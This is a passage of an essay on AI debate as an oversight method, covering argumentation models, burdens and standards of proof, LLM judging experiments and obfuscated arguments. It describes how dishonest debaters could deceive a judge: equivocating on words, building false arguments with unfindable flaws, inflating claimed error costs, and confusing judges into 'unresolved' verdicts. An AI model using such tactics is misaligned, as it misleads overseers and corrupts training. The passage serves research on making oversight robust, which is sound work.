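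*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses Betz's framework to study how two debaters' strategies affect accuracy. A computer simulation picks one position at random as the truth, gives each debater a random starting position, and then chooses at random who speaks next. In the basic version, debaters use only "valid" arguments, which don't rule out the true position. Accuracy is the share of a debater's beliefs that are true, averaged over both debaters.

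A valid argument can still make someone less accurate. Suppose p and q are true and r is false, and Alice accepts p but rejects q and r. The argument "p, therefore q" forces her to change her mind about p or q. If she accepts q, she will be right about all three, but if she rejects p instead, she will be right about only one, down from two. On average, though, debaters become more accurate as false positions disappear, and if only the true position remains, both debaters must hold it.

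Handfield and colleagues compared sixteen strategies, which differ in whose beliefs a debater uses as premises and whose beliefs the conclusion supports or contradicts. Accuracy tended to be highest when at least one debater used a "bold" strategy, such as starting from things the opponent believes and arguing for something the opponent rejects. Debaters did much worse when both used "conservative" strategies, which always leave at least one person's beliefs undisturbed. AI debaters who look for contradictions in each other's positions would be using something like the bold strategy.

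The advantage of bold strategies depended on the arguments being valid. In another version of the model, debaters sometimes accepted an invalid argument, which ruled out the truth. Later arguments could then take them further from it, and in long debates less argumentative strategies did better. For example, if each argument independently has a 5% chance of ruling out the truth, the chance that the truth is still available after twenty arguments is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

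This result partly reflects a simplification in the model, where an argument that rules out a position does so permanently. In Dung's theory, a later objection can defeat a bad argument and restore the position it ruled out. Real debates are closer to Dung's theory, provided someone notices the mistake. But the model's good results also depend on a simplification. In its basic version, no argument can rule out the truth, so accuracy is bound to improve if enough arguments appear. In a real debate on a conceptual question, nobody can tell which arguments rule out the truth.

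Handfield and colleagues also modelled debaters who value truth but dislike changing their minds. A debater's payoff is u = w·v − d, where v is the debater's final number of true beliefs, d is the number of times the debater changed belief about any proposition, and w is the value of a true belief. If w is 2, gaining one true belief isn't worth three changes of mind. Each debater may then prefer to leave the disruptive work of exploring alternatives to the other. Surprisingly, making both care more about truth sometimes led to a worse equilibrium. AI debaters competing for a judge's vote don't face this penalty for changing beliefs, but it could affect people who debate to make up their own minds.

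Kopecky (2025), in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, used the same kind of model with larger groups. The simulated debaters accepted the validity of every argument they heard, yet the group could still split into opposing camps when they kept building arguments to strengthen their own positions. Groups became less polarised when debaters took other people's beliefs into account in their arguments. A split between well-informed people therefore doesn't prove that some of them are being irrational.

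When arguments leave several positions open, a group can't always settle the matter by voting. Suppose the board accepts that it should fund research if the research is likely to succeed and future lives count equally. Three members then vote as follows.

| | Research is likely to succeed | Future lives count equally | Fund research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | yes |
| Second member | yes | no | no |
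| Third member | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's position is consistent with the argument, but the majority's isn't. In Kopecky's simulations, inconsistent majorities were strongly associated with a wide variety of opinions in the group, but not with polarisation. An overseer who combines the verdicts of several judges on the parts of a question could have the same problem.

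Debate between language models may not produce even the average improvement seen in the basic simulations. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, cite earlier work in which several models exchanged answers and revised their own. Without some feature that favours corrections, the group's expected accuracy stayed the same from one round to the next. The models also tended to grow more confident as the debate went on, whether or not they had reason to.

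### Degrees of acceptability

Dung's definitions place an argument either in or out of a set, but a weak objection may make an argument less convincing without refuting it. A later family of rules, called graded semantics, gives each argument a score instead. Many of these rules also account for support between arguments as well as attacks.

In one such rule, Quantitative Argumentation Debate (QuAD), every argument starts with a weight w between 0 and 1. Attacks from arguments with scores a₁, a₂ and so on reduce it to

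w × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

Support from arguments with scores s₁, s₂ and so on raises it to

1 − (1 − w) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

If an argument has both attackers and supporters, its score is the average of the two results, so a weak objection does less damage than a strong one.

Suppose all four arguments in the surgeon chain start at 0.5. Nothing attacks D, so it stays at 0.5. C falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, B gets 0.375, and A gets about 0.31. Removing D raises A's score only to 0.375, whereas under Dung's rule it reversed the verdict on A. If every argument starts at 1, the scores are all 0 or 1 and match Dung's verdicts.

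A graded score can make a judge less vulnerable to a single missing objection, but someone has to choose the starting weights. On conceptual questions, the disagreement is often about those weights, as with Bob's intuition about the surgeon. Expert ratings of individual arguments could supply some of the weights.

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models rank arguments in the same order as QuAD. They used 19 debates from DebatePedia, a collection of arguments for and against various positions, and the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury. People had already marked which arguments attacked or supported which. The models saw the arguments in order, without these links, and ranked them by strength. For the QuAD ranking, the researchers gave every argument a starting weight of 0.5.

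The figures below are average correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. A correlation of 1 means the same order as QuAD, and 0 means no relationship. In the last column, the models saw three worked examples and reasoned step by step.

| Debate | Number of arguments | Plain instructions | Examples and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |
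| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

With plain instructions, the models' rankings were only weakly related to QuAD's. The examples and reasoning brought them much closer and reduced the influence of an argument's length and position. The models did worse on the two long acts than on the short one, which is a concern for AI debates with many turns. But all four models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

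A low correlation also doesn't prove that a model judges arguments badly. If all arguments start with equal weight, QuAD scores a silly remark that nobody answered at 0.5, while an excellent argument that drew one objection may score 0.25. A model that ranked the excellent argument higher would have a lower correlation with QuAD. Sanayei and colleagues chose QuAD partly because earlier research found that its principles match human judgements of argument strength. Even so, the experiment is a more direct test of whether models can follow the structure of a debate than of whether they can recognise good arguments.

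A score can also give debaters poor incentives. Giovannelli and Kent designed a system in which language models debate questions where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Each model tries to maximise the strength of its thesis, which by default is

(average strength of its claims) × n/(n + 1),

where n is the number of claims. One claim with a strength of 0.9 gives the thesis a strength of 0.45, while nine claims averaging 0.6 give it 0.54. The formula rewards broad support, but it could also reward a debater for adding several mediocre claims to one good one.

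Another of the system's rules caps a claim's strength at that of its weakest premise. This prevents a debater from building a confident conclusion on a doubtful premise, but the cap may still be too high. If a claim needs three independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%, yet the rule would allow the claim a strength of 0.8.

In Giovannelli and Kent's experiments, the values they assigned to the AI adjudicator determined the overall direction of the debates. The same debaters may therefore reach different conclusions under a utilitarian adjudicator than under one that judges by strict duties. Each conclusion might be highly defensible by its own adjudicator's standards.

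### How much attack a position can withstand

Nobody can test a philosophical position against every possible objection, so a more realistic aim is to measure how much criticism it has survived. *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I* (Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli et al.) calls this bounded defensibility and defines it as the amount of computational "firepower" that a group of arguments can withstand before an opponent defeats it. The limits on that firepower include the attackers' time, number of attempts and reasoning ability.

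In some parts of logic, a failed search for objections can be conclusive. Bricman and colleagues give the example of semantic tableaux, a method of systematically searching for a counterexample to a formula. If the search covers every possibility and finds no counterexample, the formula is valid. Debates in ordinary language have no comparable list of possibilities to check.

How much a failed search for flaws shows depends on how likely it was to find one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a position has a fatal flaw, and 100 independent attacks all fail to find one. If each attack had a 5% chance of finding an existing flaw, the chance that the position has one falls to about 0.6%. If each attack had only a 0.1% chance, it falls to about 48%, so the 100 failures show almost nothing. For conceptual questions, nobody knows which figure is closer. Repeated attacks by the same AI model also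 aren't independent, since the model may miss the same flaw every time.

Bricman and colleagues also built a debating model, DebateGPT, and ArgRank, a method for scoring its debates. ArgRank resembles the method Google used to rank web pages by the links between them. It links the debaters' statements in a network, and a second AI model estimates how compatible two statements are, which determines the strength of their link. The researchers point out that this second model learned from human writing, so the scores may be unreliable when an argument depends on something no human has known.

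They considered settling each question of compatibility with a smaller debate, but someone would have to score that debate too. If each debate were scored by another, the debates would never end, and stopping at any point would bring back the original scoring model.

A position can also survive because judges fail to recognise a good objection. Bricman and colleagues note that views people once found sensible, such as the acceptance of slavery, now seem obviously wrong. Opponents of slavery had strong arguments long before most slave-owning societies accepted them. An AI debater could have made all of these arguments and still lost before a judge who shared the views of the time. Giving the attackers more computing power would not have helped unless it also changed which objections the judge took seriously.

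Bounded defensibility is probably most informative when used to compare claims. If the hospital board knows only that the case for research survived a thousand attacks, it can't tell whether that is impressive, since the case for treatment might survive just as many. The board could have equally capable systems spend the same effort attacking both cases. If one failed early and the other held, that would be some reason to favour the survivor, provided good objections to each were equally easy to find. Short, familiar arguments may have an advantage because their defenders have had centuries to prepare replies.

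## Who must prove what, and how strongly

When the arguments for two answers are evenly balanced, Dung's cautious rule accepts neither, but the judge in an AI debate usually has to name a winner. Courts have the same problem, so they decide in advance which side loses if it fails to establish a point (the burden of proof) and how strong its case must be (the standard of proof).

Two judges can agree about every argument in a debate and still give opposite verdicts because they apply different burdens or standards of proof. When questions have an answer key, researchers can try several rules and keep the one that produces the fewest mistakes. Conceptual questions have no answer key, so someone has to choose the rule on other grounds.

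### Three burdens in a murder trial

In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor distinguish three things that lawyers call a burden of proof. One of their examples is a murder trial in which the accused pleads self-defence.

The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence for the court to consider a point at all. It is easy to meet, and some courts ask only for evidence on which reasonable people could disagree. The accused bears this burden for self-defence, since the prosecution can't anticipate every excuse. If the accused offers no evidence, the judge doesn't let the jury consider self-defence.

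The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the jury is still in doubt once all the evidence is in. In a criminal trial, it stays with the prosecution throughout. Once a witness has testified that the victim threatened the accused with a knife, for example, the prosecution has to disprove self-defence.

The tactical burden falls on whichever side would probably lose if the trial stopped now, and the law doesn't assign it. After the testimony about the knife, that side is the prosecution, so it calls a witness who says the accused had time to run away. Now the defence would probably lose, so it shows that this witness was a friend of the victim. The tactical burden has changed sides each time, while the burden of persuasion has stayed on the same side.

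Civil courts divide the burden of proof differently from criminal courts. Suppose a man proves that he offered a woman a contract and she accepted, and she replies that she was insane at the time. She has to persuade the court of this, so she loses if the evidence about her sanity is evenly balanced. In a murder trial, evenly balanced evidence about self-defence would lead to an acquittal.

Prakken and Sartor stress that when a side fails to meet its burden of persuasion, a reasonable judge is not convinced of its claim, but need not be convinced that the claim is false. Developers can easily overlook this difference when training AI. If Alice fails to prove that GPT-5 is conscious and the developer records "GPT-5 is not conscious" as the correct answer, the model will learn a conclusion that nobody proved.

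A party can also lose a case by leaving a claim unanswered. In Dutch and Italian civil courts, the judge must accept a factual claim that the other side doesn't contest. A debate judge who treats every unanswered point as conceded applies the same rule, but with less justification if debaters have only 100 words a turn. A debater could then win by making ten weak claims, because the opponent would have room to answer only three or four.

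### Presumptions

A presumption shifts a burden from one side to the other. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, analyses it as an inference from a fact and a rule. For example, Dutch law presumes that whoever possesses a bicycle owns it. If a man suing over damage to his bicycle proves that he possessed it, the other side has to show that it wasn't his. Similarly, someone the English police catch carrying burglary tools has to offer an innocent explanation.

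Ordinary inferences depend on evidence, but a presumption can rest on a rule that people accept for practical reasons, such as keeping a discussion going when nobody can prove a premise. When a presumption applies, the other side can't demand proof as it normally could, but it can still offer evidence against the conclusion.

Philosophers have proposed presumptions for arguments in general. In the nineteenth century, Richard Whately, an Anglican archbishop, held that there is a presumption in favour of prevailing opinions and existing institutions, including the Church. Walton reports that even Alfred Sidgwick, who developed Whately's view, conceded that this might be only an appeal to popularity. Whately's rule would favour keeping the hospital board's money in research because it is already there, and in a society that kept slaves it would have put the burden of proof on the abolitionists.

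### When neither side proves its case

An unmet burden of proof can have two effects. Prakken and Sartor illustrate them in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* with the example of a patient who sues a doctor for negligence, where the evidence about negligence is evenly balanced.

If a patient has to prove that a doctor was negligent and fails, the patient hasn't established a right to compensation, but the court can remain undecided about whether the doctor was negligent. In Italian law, however, the doctor has to prove that there was no negligence. If the doctor fails, the court must treat the negligence as established, and the patient wins. Prakken and Sartor call this an inverted burden, because failing to prove a claim means that the opposite claim holds.

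Courts sometimes place the burden of proof on the side with better access to the evidence. A doctor, for example, presumably knows more than the patient about what happened during an operation. This reason rarely applies to AI debate, because both debaters are often copies of the same model and have seen the same material.

### The Carneades model

Dung's theory does not represent burdens of proof, because it records only which arguments attack which. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) adds them by breaking each argument into premises and assigning the burden of supporting each premise to one side.

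Suppose Alice cites a health economist who says that the money would treat 400 patients. Alice's claim about what the economist said is an ordinary premise, so she must support it from the start. Her claim that the economist is an expert on this treatment could be an assumption, which stands until Bob questions it, and then Alice must defend it. A payment from the manufacturer to the economist would be an exception. Bob can't defeat the argument merely by asking about payments, and has to produce some evidence of one. Without this rule, he could keep Alice busy with insinuations until she ran out of turns.

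Each claim in the model also has its own standard of proof. The 2007 paper defines three simple standards but does not present them as accurate models of legal ones. *A Formal Model of Legal Proof Standards and Burdens*, by Gordon and Walton, later defined four that follow the law more closely. An audience, such as a judge or jury, gives each argument a weight from 0 to 1. An argument counts only if its premises hold and no exception applies to it.

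| Standard | The audience accepts a claim if |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | at least one argument supports it |
| Preponderance of evidence | the strongest supporting argument outweighs the strongest opposing one |
| Clear and convincing evidence | it meets the preponderance standard, the strongest supporting argument weighs more than α, and its lead is more than β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | it meets the clear and convincing standard, and the strongest opposing argument weighs less than γ |

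The thresholds α, β and γ depend on the type of case. Suppose Alice's best argument for funding treatment has a weight of 0.6, Bob's best argument against it has a weight of 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 0.2. Alice's claim meets the preponderance standard because her argument outweighs Bob's. It fails the clear and convincing standard because her lead is only 0.1, which is less than β. The opposite claim also fails that standard because Bob's argument is weaker.

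If Alice found an argument with a weight of 0.95, her lead of 0.45 would meet the clear and convincing standard. But with γ at 0.3, her claim would still not be beyond reasonable doubt, because Bob's argument, though outweighed, would be a serious reason for doubt.

Both a claim and its opposite can meet the scintilla standard, so the standard can't settle a dispute. It could still help an overseer decide which questions are worth debating.

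Gordon and Walton compare the strongest arguments on each side instead of adding up the weights, because several arguments may depend on the same evidence. This stops a debater from gaining anything by making the same point in five ways. But five independent arguments also count for no more than the strongest of them, unless someone combines them into a single argument with its own weight. That is a serious drawback in philosophy, where the case for a theory often consists of many considerations of moderate strength.

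Prakken and Sartor object instead that Carneades separates standards from burdens. To give the accused the burden of production in the murder trial, a user has to list self-defence as an exception. If the evidence of self-defence then leaves the jury in doubt, the accused hasn't established the exception, and the model produces a conviction where a court would acquit. To get an acquittal, the user has to rewrite the prosecution's argument halfway through, adding the absence of self-defence as a premise.

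In their own version, the standard determines when one argument defeats another. They suppose that to disprove self-defence, the prosecution's argument must outweigh the defence's by more than 0.8. Weights of 0.95 against 0.05 meet that standard, but weights of 0.7 against 0.3 leave the question open, so the prosecution hasn't proved its case.

AI systems can already assign such standards. *CAF-Gen* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to convert 402 persuasive essays into Carneades form, including a standard of proof for every claim. A second copy of the model checked the results and eventually accepted 91% of them. But the researchers had no large set of correct answers to compare the standards with, so they measured only how well the converted essays preserved the original structure. If an AI chose the standard in the hospital debate, where the weights are 0.6 and 0.5,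 that choice alone could decide the verdict.

### Setting the standard by the cost of mistakes

Walton describes a flight on which the pilot told passengers to fasten their seat belts again, while admitting there was no evidence of more turbulence. Wearing a belt unnecessarily is a small nuisance, but not wearing one in turbulence can lead to injury. The pilot was in effect requiring stronger proof to assume a smooth flight than to assume a rough one.

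We can work out how strong the proof should be. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)A < pR, which rearranges to

p > A / (A + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the civil courts' standard of "more probable than not". If A is 9 and R is 1, the threshold is 0.9. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If an injury from turbulence is 99 times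 as bad as the discomfort of wearing a seat belt, a pilot should be more than 99% sure of a smooth flight before letting passengers unfasten their belts.

A judge who can decline to answer needs two thresholds. Suppose wrongly accepting the claim costs A = 9, wrongly rejecting it costs R = 1, and leaving the question open costs U, perhaps because the board has to pay for another study. If p is the probability that the claim is true, both verdicts have an expected cost of 0.9 when p is 0.9, so declining is worthwhile only if U is less than 0.9. If U is 0.5, the judge should accept the claim when p is above about 0.94, reject it when p is below 0.5, and leave it open in between.

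A judge who uses this formula has to estimate the probability separately, because the weights in Carneades aren't probabilities. Gordon and Walton reject attempts to define legal standards as probabilities, and a weight of 0.6 on an argument doesn't mean its conclusion has a 60% chance of being true. Prakken and Sartor treat such weights as shorthand for comparisons in words, such as "much stronger".

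### Probabilities and costs for conceptual questions

We can test whether a weather forecaster is well calibrated by checking that it rains on about nine in ten of the days given a 90% chance of rain. Nobody can run this test on a judge who is 90% confident that GPT-5 is conscious, so requiring 90% confidence limits how often the judge accepts such claims but not how many of the accepted claims are false.

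If the right answer were whatever careful deliberation would endorse, the probability would be easier to interpret, as a forecast of how that deliberation would end. Researchers could check some of these forecasts by having a group deliberate for months. If there is no right answer of any kind, no verdict can be mistaken, and A and R have no meaning.

The losses from a wrong verdict are harder to define, because they can depend on the question under debate. Take the earlier choice between saving 40 lives now through treatment and 60 in twenty years through research. If Bob is right that future lives count equally, rejecting his claim loses 20 lives. If a 3% annual discount is correct, accepting his claim loses the equivalent of about 7. The formula gives a threshold of 7/27, or about 0.26, so the board should fund research even if it thinks Bob is probably wrong, as long as it gives his claim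 more than a 26% chance of being right.

This calculation assumes that a loss of 20 lives on one moral view can be compared directly with a loss of 7 on the other. Philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons between moral theories make sense. A supporter of discounting could also object that the size of the loss is no reason to believe that future lives count equally. That is correct, but the board uses the formula to decide how to act, not what to believe.

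Debaters could also exploit the weight the judge gives to each kind of error. If Bob persuades the judge that wrongly rejecting his claim would be a million times worse than wrongly accepting it, the threshold for accepting it falls to about one in a million. He could then win with almost no evidence. This repeats his argument about a trillion future people but applies it to the standard of proof. An overseer could reduce the danger by having someone other than the debaters set these weights before the debate begins, although that person might also get them wrong.

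### The rule inside a forced choice

Most debate experiments have a judge choose between two answers without stating a burden of proof, but the verdict still depends on one. A judge who picks the likelier answer is using a threshold of 50%, which treats both mistakes as equally bad. If the two sides seem exactly equal, the judge has to break the tie by some habit, such as favouring whoever spoke last, and that habit then works as a burden of proof that nobody chose.

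Suppose the judge of the hospital debate finishes 70% confident that the board should fund treatment. The verdict depends on the rule.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Choose the likelier answer | Fund treatment |
| Keep funding research unless the judge is 90% confident in treatment | Keep funding research |
| Fund treatment unless the judge is 90% confident in research | Fund treatment |
| Give an answer only if the judge is 90% confident in it | Unresolved |

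A default is simple to apply, and it suits a judge whose confidence persuasive debaters can easily push from 40% to 70%. It also changes what the debaters must do. In the protocol that Lechner and colleagues analyse, the judge decides whether the debate proves the Proposer's answer, and the Responder wins if it doesn't. This works well in mathematics, where a strong enough Proposer can prove a true answer. But nearly every philosophical claim is open to some reasonable doubt, so a strict judge might let the Responder win against true and false answers alike.

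Another option is to put the burden of proof on whichever side makes the riskier claim. A developer who says that a new AI system is safe to release would have to prove it, because releasing a dangerous system is usually worse than delaying a safe one. This rule gives no clear guidance on whether an AI system is conscious, because each debater can call the other's claim the riskier one. Wrongly denying that the system is conscious could lead people to ignore suffering on an enormous scale, while wrongly accepting that it is could divert money and care from people who need them.

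A judge could instead report a probability. Michael and colleagues recommend this so that judges can express uncertainty when a debate is uninformative, and confusing questions do less damage. Training can use the probability directly as a reward, but an overseer making a yes-or-no decision still needs a threshold to decide whether 55% is enough.

### An adjudicator that may leave a point open

Giovannelli and Kent's 2026 debate system allows an exchange to end unresolved. One AI challenges a claim, the AI that made it responds, and a third, the adjudicator, scores both sides from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics. The adjudicator combines each side's scores using weights the user chose. If one side leads by at least a threshold τ, it wins the exchange. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved.

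Suppose the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.6, and τ is 0.2. If logic and ethics count equally, both sides score 0.55 and the point stays open. If only logic counts, the challenger wins by 0.3. If only ethics counts, the defender wins by the same margin. Being able to leave a point open therefore doesn't make the adjudicator neutral, because the weights determine which points stay open.

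Giovannelli and Kent found that the adjudicator's values steered the outcome of AI debates on topics including free will. In the free will debates, one debater reasoned as an empiricist, who holds that knowledge comes from observation, and the other as a believer in the supernatural. Each setting had ten debates of five rounds, all starting from the same beliefs, and OpenAI's o4-mini played every role. When the adjudicator judged by logic alone, or by logic and ethics together, the empiricist did better because its opponent's claims failed when challenged on whether any evidence could disprove them. When the adjudicator judged only by a duty-based ethics, the believer in the supernatural did better, although the arguments were similar. In practice, a rule that claims must be open to disproof places a burden on anyone who believes in the supernatural.

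The handling of unresolved exchanges also puts the burden of persuasion on the challenger. If the challenger wins, the defender has to weaken its position. If the exchange is unresolved, the defender adds a note of the uncertainty, but the note doesn't affect the thesis's strength score, so the challenge counts for no more than a failed one. A different design could lower the score slightly for each unresolved challenge, but then debaters could steadily lower the score of a sound position by raising challenges that nobody can settle.

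Training debaters with an "unresolved" verdict can also reward them for confusing the judge. If a win earns 1, a loss −1 and an unresolved debate 0, a debater that expects to lose does better by confusing the judge enough to leave the debate unresolved. The incentive also exists when the judge must pick a winner, since confusion might give the debater even odds of winning, but an "unresolved" verdict makes the benefit certain.

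### What debate can borrow from courts

Besides setting burdens of proof, courts limit what a jury may hear. In United States federal courts, relevant evidence is admissible unless a rule excludes it. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude it if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or needless repetition substantially outweigh its value as proof.

AI debate could use similar rules. A developer could train debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or have a mediator remove those arguments before the judge reads the transcript. A ban on needless repetition would help against the debater who rewords one objection five times. The mediator would have to recognise that the five objections are the same, but that is easier than deciding whether the objection is right.

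Unfair prejudice is harder to identify in ethics than in a trial. A photograph of the victim's injuries may inflame a jury without helping it decide who caused them, so excluding it can make the verdict more accurate. If Alice shows the hospital board a film of patients in pain, the film may also bias its members, but the severity of the pain is directly relevant to what they should do. A mediator who removed everything that stirs emotion would favour theories that treat emotions as poor evidence.

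Some legal rules serve purposes other than finding the truth, so it would be a mistake to copy legal rules on the assumption that centuries of use have made them reliable guides to it. Lawyers can keep their clients' confidences even when disclosure would reveal the truth, because the law values the relationship between lawyer and client. The criminal standard of proof allows more wrongful acquittals in order to reduce wrongful convictions, whereas an overseer with well-calibrated probabilities who wanted as many correct verdicts as possible would use a threshold of 0.5. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) also notes a dispute about how far legal burdens apply outside court.

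Courts sometimes discover their mistakes. DNA tests have shown that juries convicted innocent people, which has let lawyers examine which kinds of evidence misled the juries. Debates about free will have no equivalent test, so a bad rule of evidence could remain in use unnoticed.

### When the default decides the answer

The main objection to using burdens of proof in philosophy is that the choice of default may settle the question. In the hospital debate, treatment has a weight of 0.6 and research has 0.5, but the clear and convincing standard requires a lead of 0.2. Neither side can meet that standard, so the money goes to whichever side doesn't have to. The arguments can't change this unless one side builds a larger lead.

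Large leads are probably rare on questions that have divided well-informed philosophers for centuries. If so, a strict standard would return the default answer on most of them, whether or not that answer was true. Training would make this worse, because a model that learned from thousands of debates in which AI consciousness had to be proved would come to deny it. The developer might then mistake the model's confident denials for evidence.

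The debaters could argue about who should bear the burden of proof. Prakken and Sartor point out that parties to a lawsuit sometimes do this. But if the arguments about the burden are also balanced, the judge needs another burden to settle them. In law, a statute or a higher court can end the regress. Nobody has that authority over whether GPT-5 is conscious, so the overseer would have to choose who bears the burden.

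A better safeguard is to judge each debate twice, with the burden of proof on a different side each time. If treatment wins even when it bears the burden, the placement of the burden didn't decide the result. If the verdict changes with the burden, the overseer should record the question as unresolved and leave it out of the training data. This would show when the placement of the burden affects the verdict, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that affects both verdicts, such as a judge's preference for eloquent arguments. It would also leave fewer conceptual questions for training through debate.

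Leaving a question unresolved does little harm if no decision depends on the answer, as with whether numbers exist. But the hospital board has to spend its money, so it needs a default even if the debate doesn't settle the question. It can choose one for practical reasons, such as the disruption of closing a trial halfway through, without claiming that those reasons are evidence of how much future lives matter.

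## Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Even when the burden of proof is clear, a judge may not know what to do if Bob is sure that Alice's argument contains a mistake but can't say where. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated. Alice can build one without knowing where the mistake is herself, and an equally able opponent may be unable to find it. This threatens the main reason for trusting debate, which is that exposing one flaw is enough to defeat a lie.

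### Physics debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the early debates, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour were unreliable.

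Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them, so the team adopted a stricter format. Each debater supports its answer with a few subclaims, and the other objects to some of them. The debate then moves to one disputed subclaim, which the debaters break into subclaims in the same way. The judge decides the whole debate on the last, very narrow point.

Debaters could still cheat by using words with two meanings. Suppose Alice wants to show that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the second count, she says that "between" includes 5 itself. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she says that "between" excludes it.

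The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which Bob questions a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob will attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. Bob attacks the addition if the copy says that "between" includes 5, and the count if it says that 5 is excluded. If several copies disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team suggested questioning a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

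With ideal debaters, cross-examination extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably much larger. It should also help when Alice changes the meaning of "conscious" partway through an argument about AI, because Bob can ask a copy of her from earlier in the debate whether the word implies being able to suffer. But an honest debater who hasn't settled what "conscious" means could also fail this test by giving different answers at different times.

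### A false argument made of plausible steps

Cross-examination doesn't help if Alice sticks to one meaning throughout and Bob still can't find her mistake. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this in *Debate update* with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly prove that the number isn't prime, but the proof doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody has published them.

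Suppose Alice says the number is prime. She picks a value X and claims there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. He has to guess which, because if he could reliably tell, he could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range. Alice then splits the range he chose, and he has to guess again. They soon reach a tiny range that almost certainly contains no factor, and Alice wins.

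An argument in ordinary language can contain a hidden mistake in the same way. If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument is probably wrong, but Bob can't win by attacking any one step, because that step is 99% likely to be right.

Barnes and Christiano describe a way to construct an argument whose flaw nobody can find. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true. She asserts A and also that if A is true, then F is true. In formal logic, exactly one of these assertions is false, and nobody who is unsure about A can say which. She then supports each assertion with two more, built in the same way. After ten levels she has 1,024 assertions. Exactly one is false, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true.

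A judge would notice if A had nothing to do with F, so in a real debate Alice picks relevant subclaims that an honest debater might make. Each is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they had been studying.

### Why an honest argument looks the same

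The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because a true answer may need one. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics problems, each had about 30 statements before it was half finished. The largest disagreement they reached over a single statement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

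Suppose Alice gives an honest 100-step argument and Bob, who is now dishonest, says it must have a mistake somewhere. He sounds exactly like the honest Bob who knew that RSA-2048 had factors. Every step the judge checks is correct, but nearly every step would also be correct if Bob were right. If one step were flawed, a judge who checked 20 at random would have an 80% chance of missing it. In a million-step argument with one flaw, a judge who checked a thousand random steps would miss it 99.9% of the time.

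A judge who accepts every argument in which Bob can't locate a flaw will accept obfuscated ones, but rejecting an argument whenever Bob says it contains a hidden flaw will also rule out every correct argument that is intricate.

In the RSA-2048 case, Bob can answer Alice by explaining that finding factors is extremely hard, so his failure to find any is no evidence that she is right. It was harder to give the judge a reason like this in the physics debates, because an expert's sense that Alice has set a problem up badly may rest only on experience with many other problems.

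Researchers had hoped that debaters could show an enormous argument to be trustworthy by exploring a small part of it. But they concluded that judges can trust only two kinds of argument: those small enough to search for a single flaw, and those that would be wrong only if they contained many flaws.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) takes the approach of searching the whole argument. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. In the paper's protocols, an honest debater can always succeed using polynomially many steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many.

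This method requires the debaters to write out a complete argument that a person could judge. A programmer defending a large program would have to document how and why every piece of it works and answer every plausible criticism in advance. Bob can then search the text line by line, and the judge only has to settle a line the debaters dispute. Writing everything out is practical for an argument of a hundred steps but not for one of a trillion.

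### Putting probabilities on doubtful steps

A programmer may be sure that a long, tangled function has a bug without being able to find it, but can still estimate which parts are likely to be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built prover-estimator debate on this idea. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely its parts are to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
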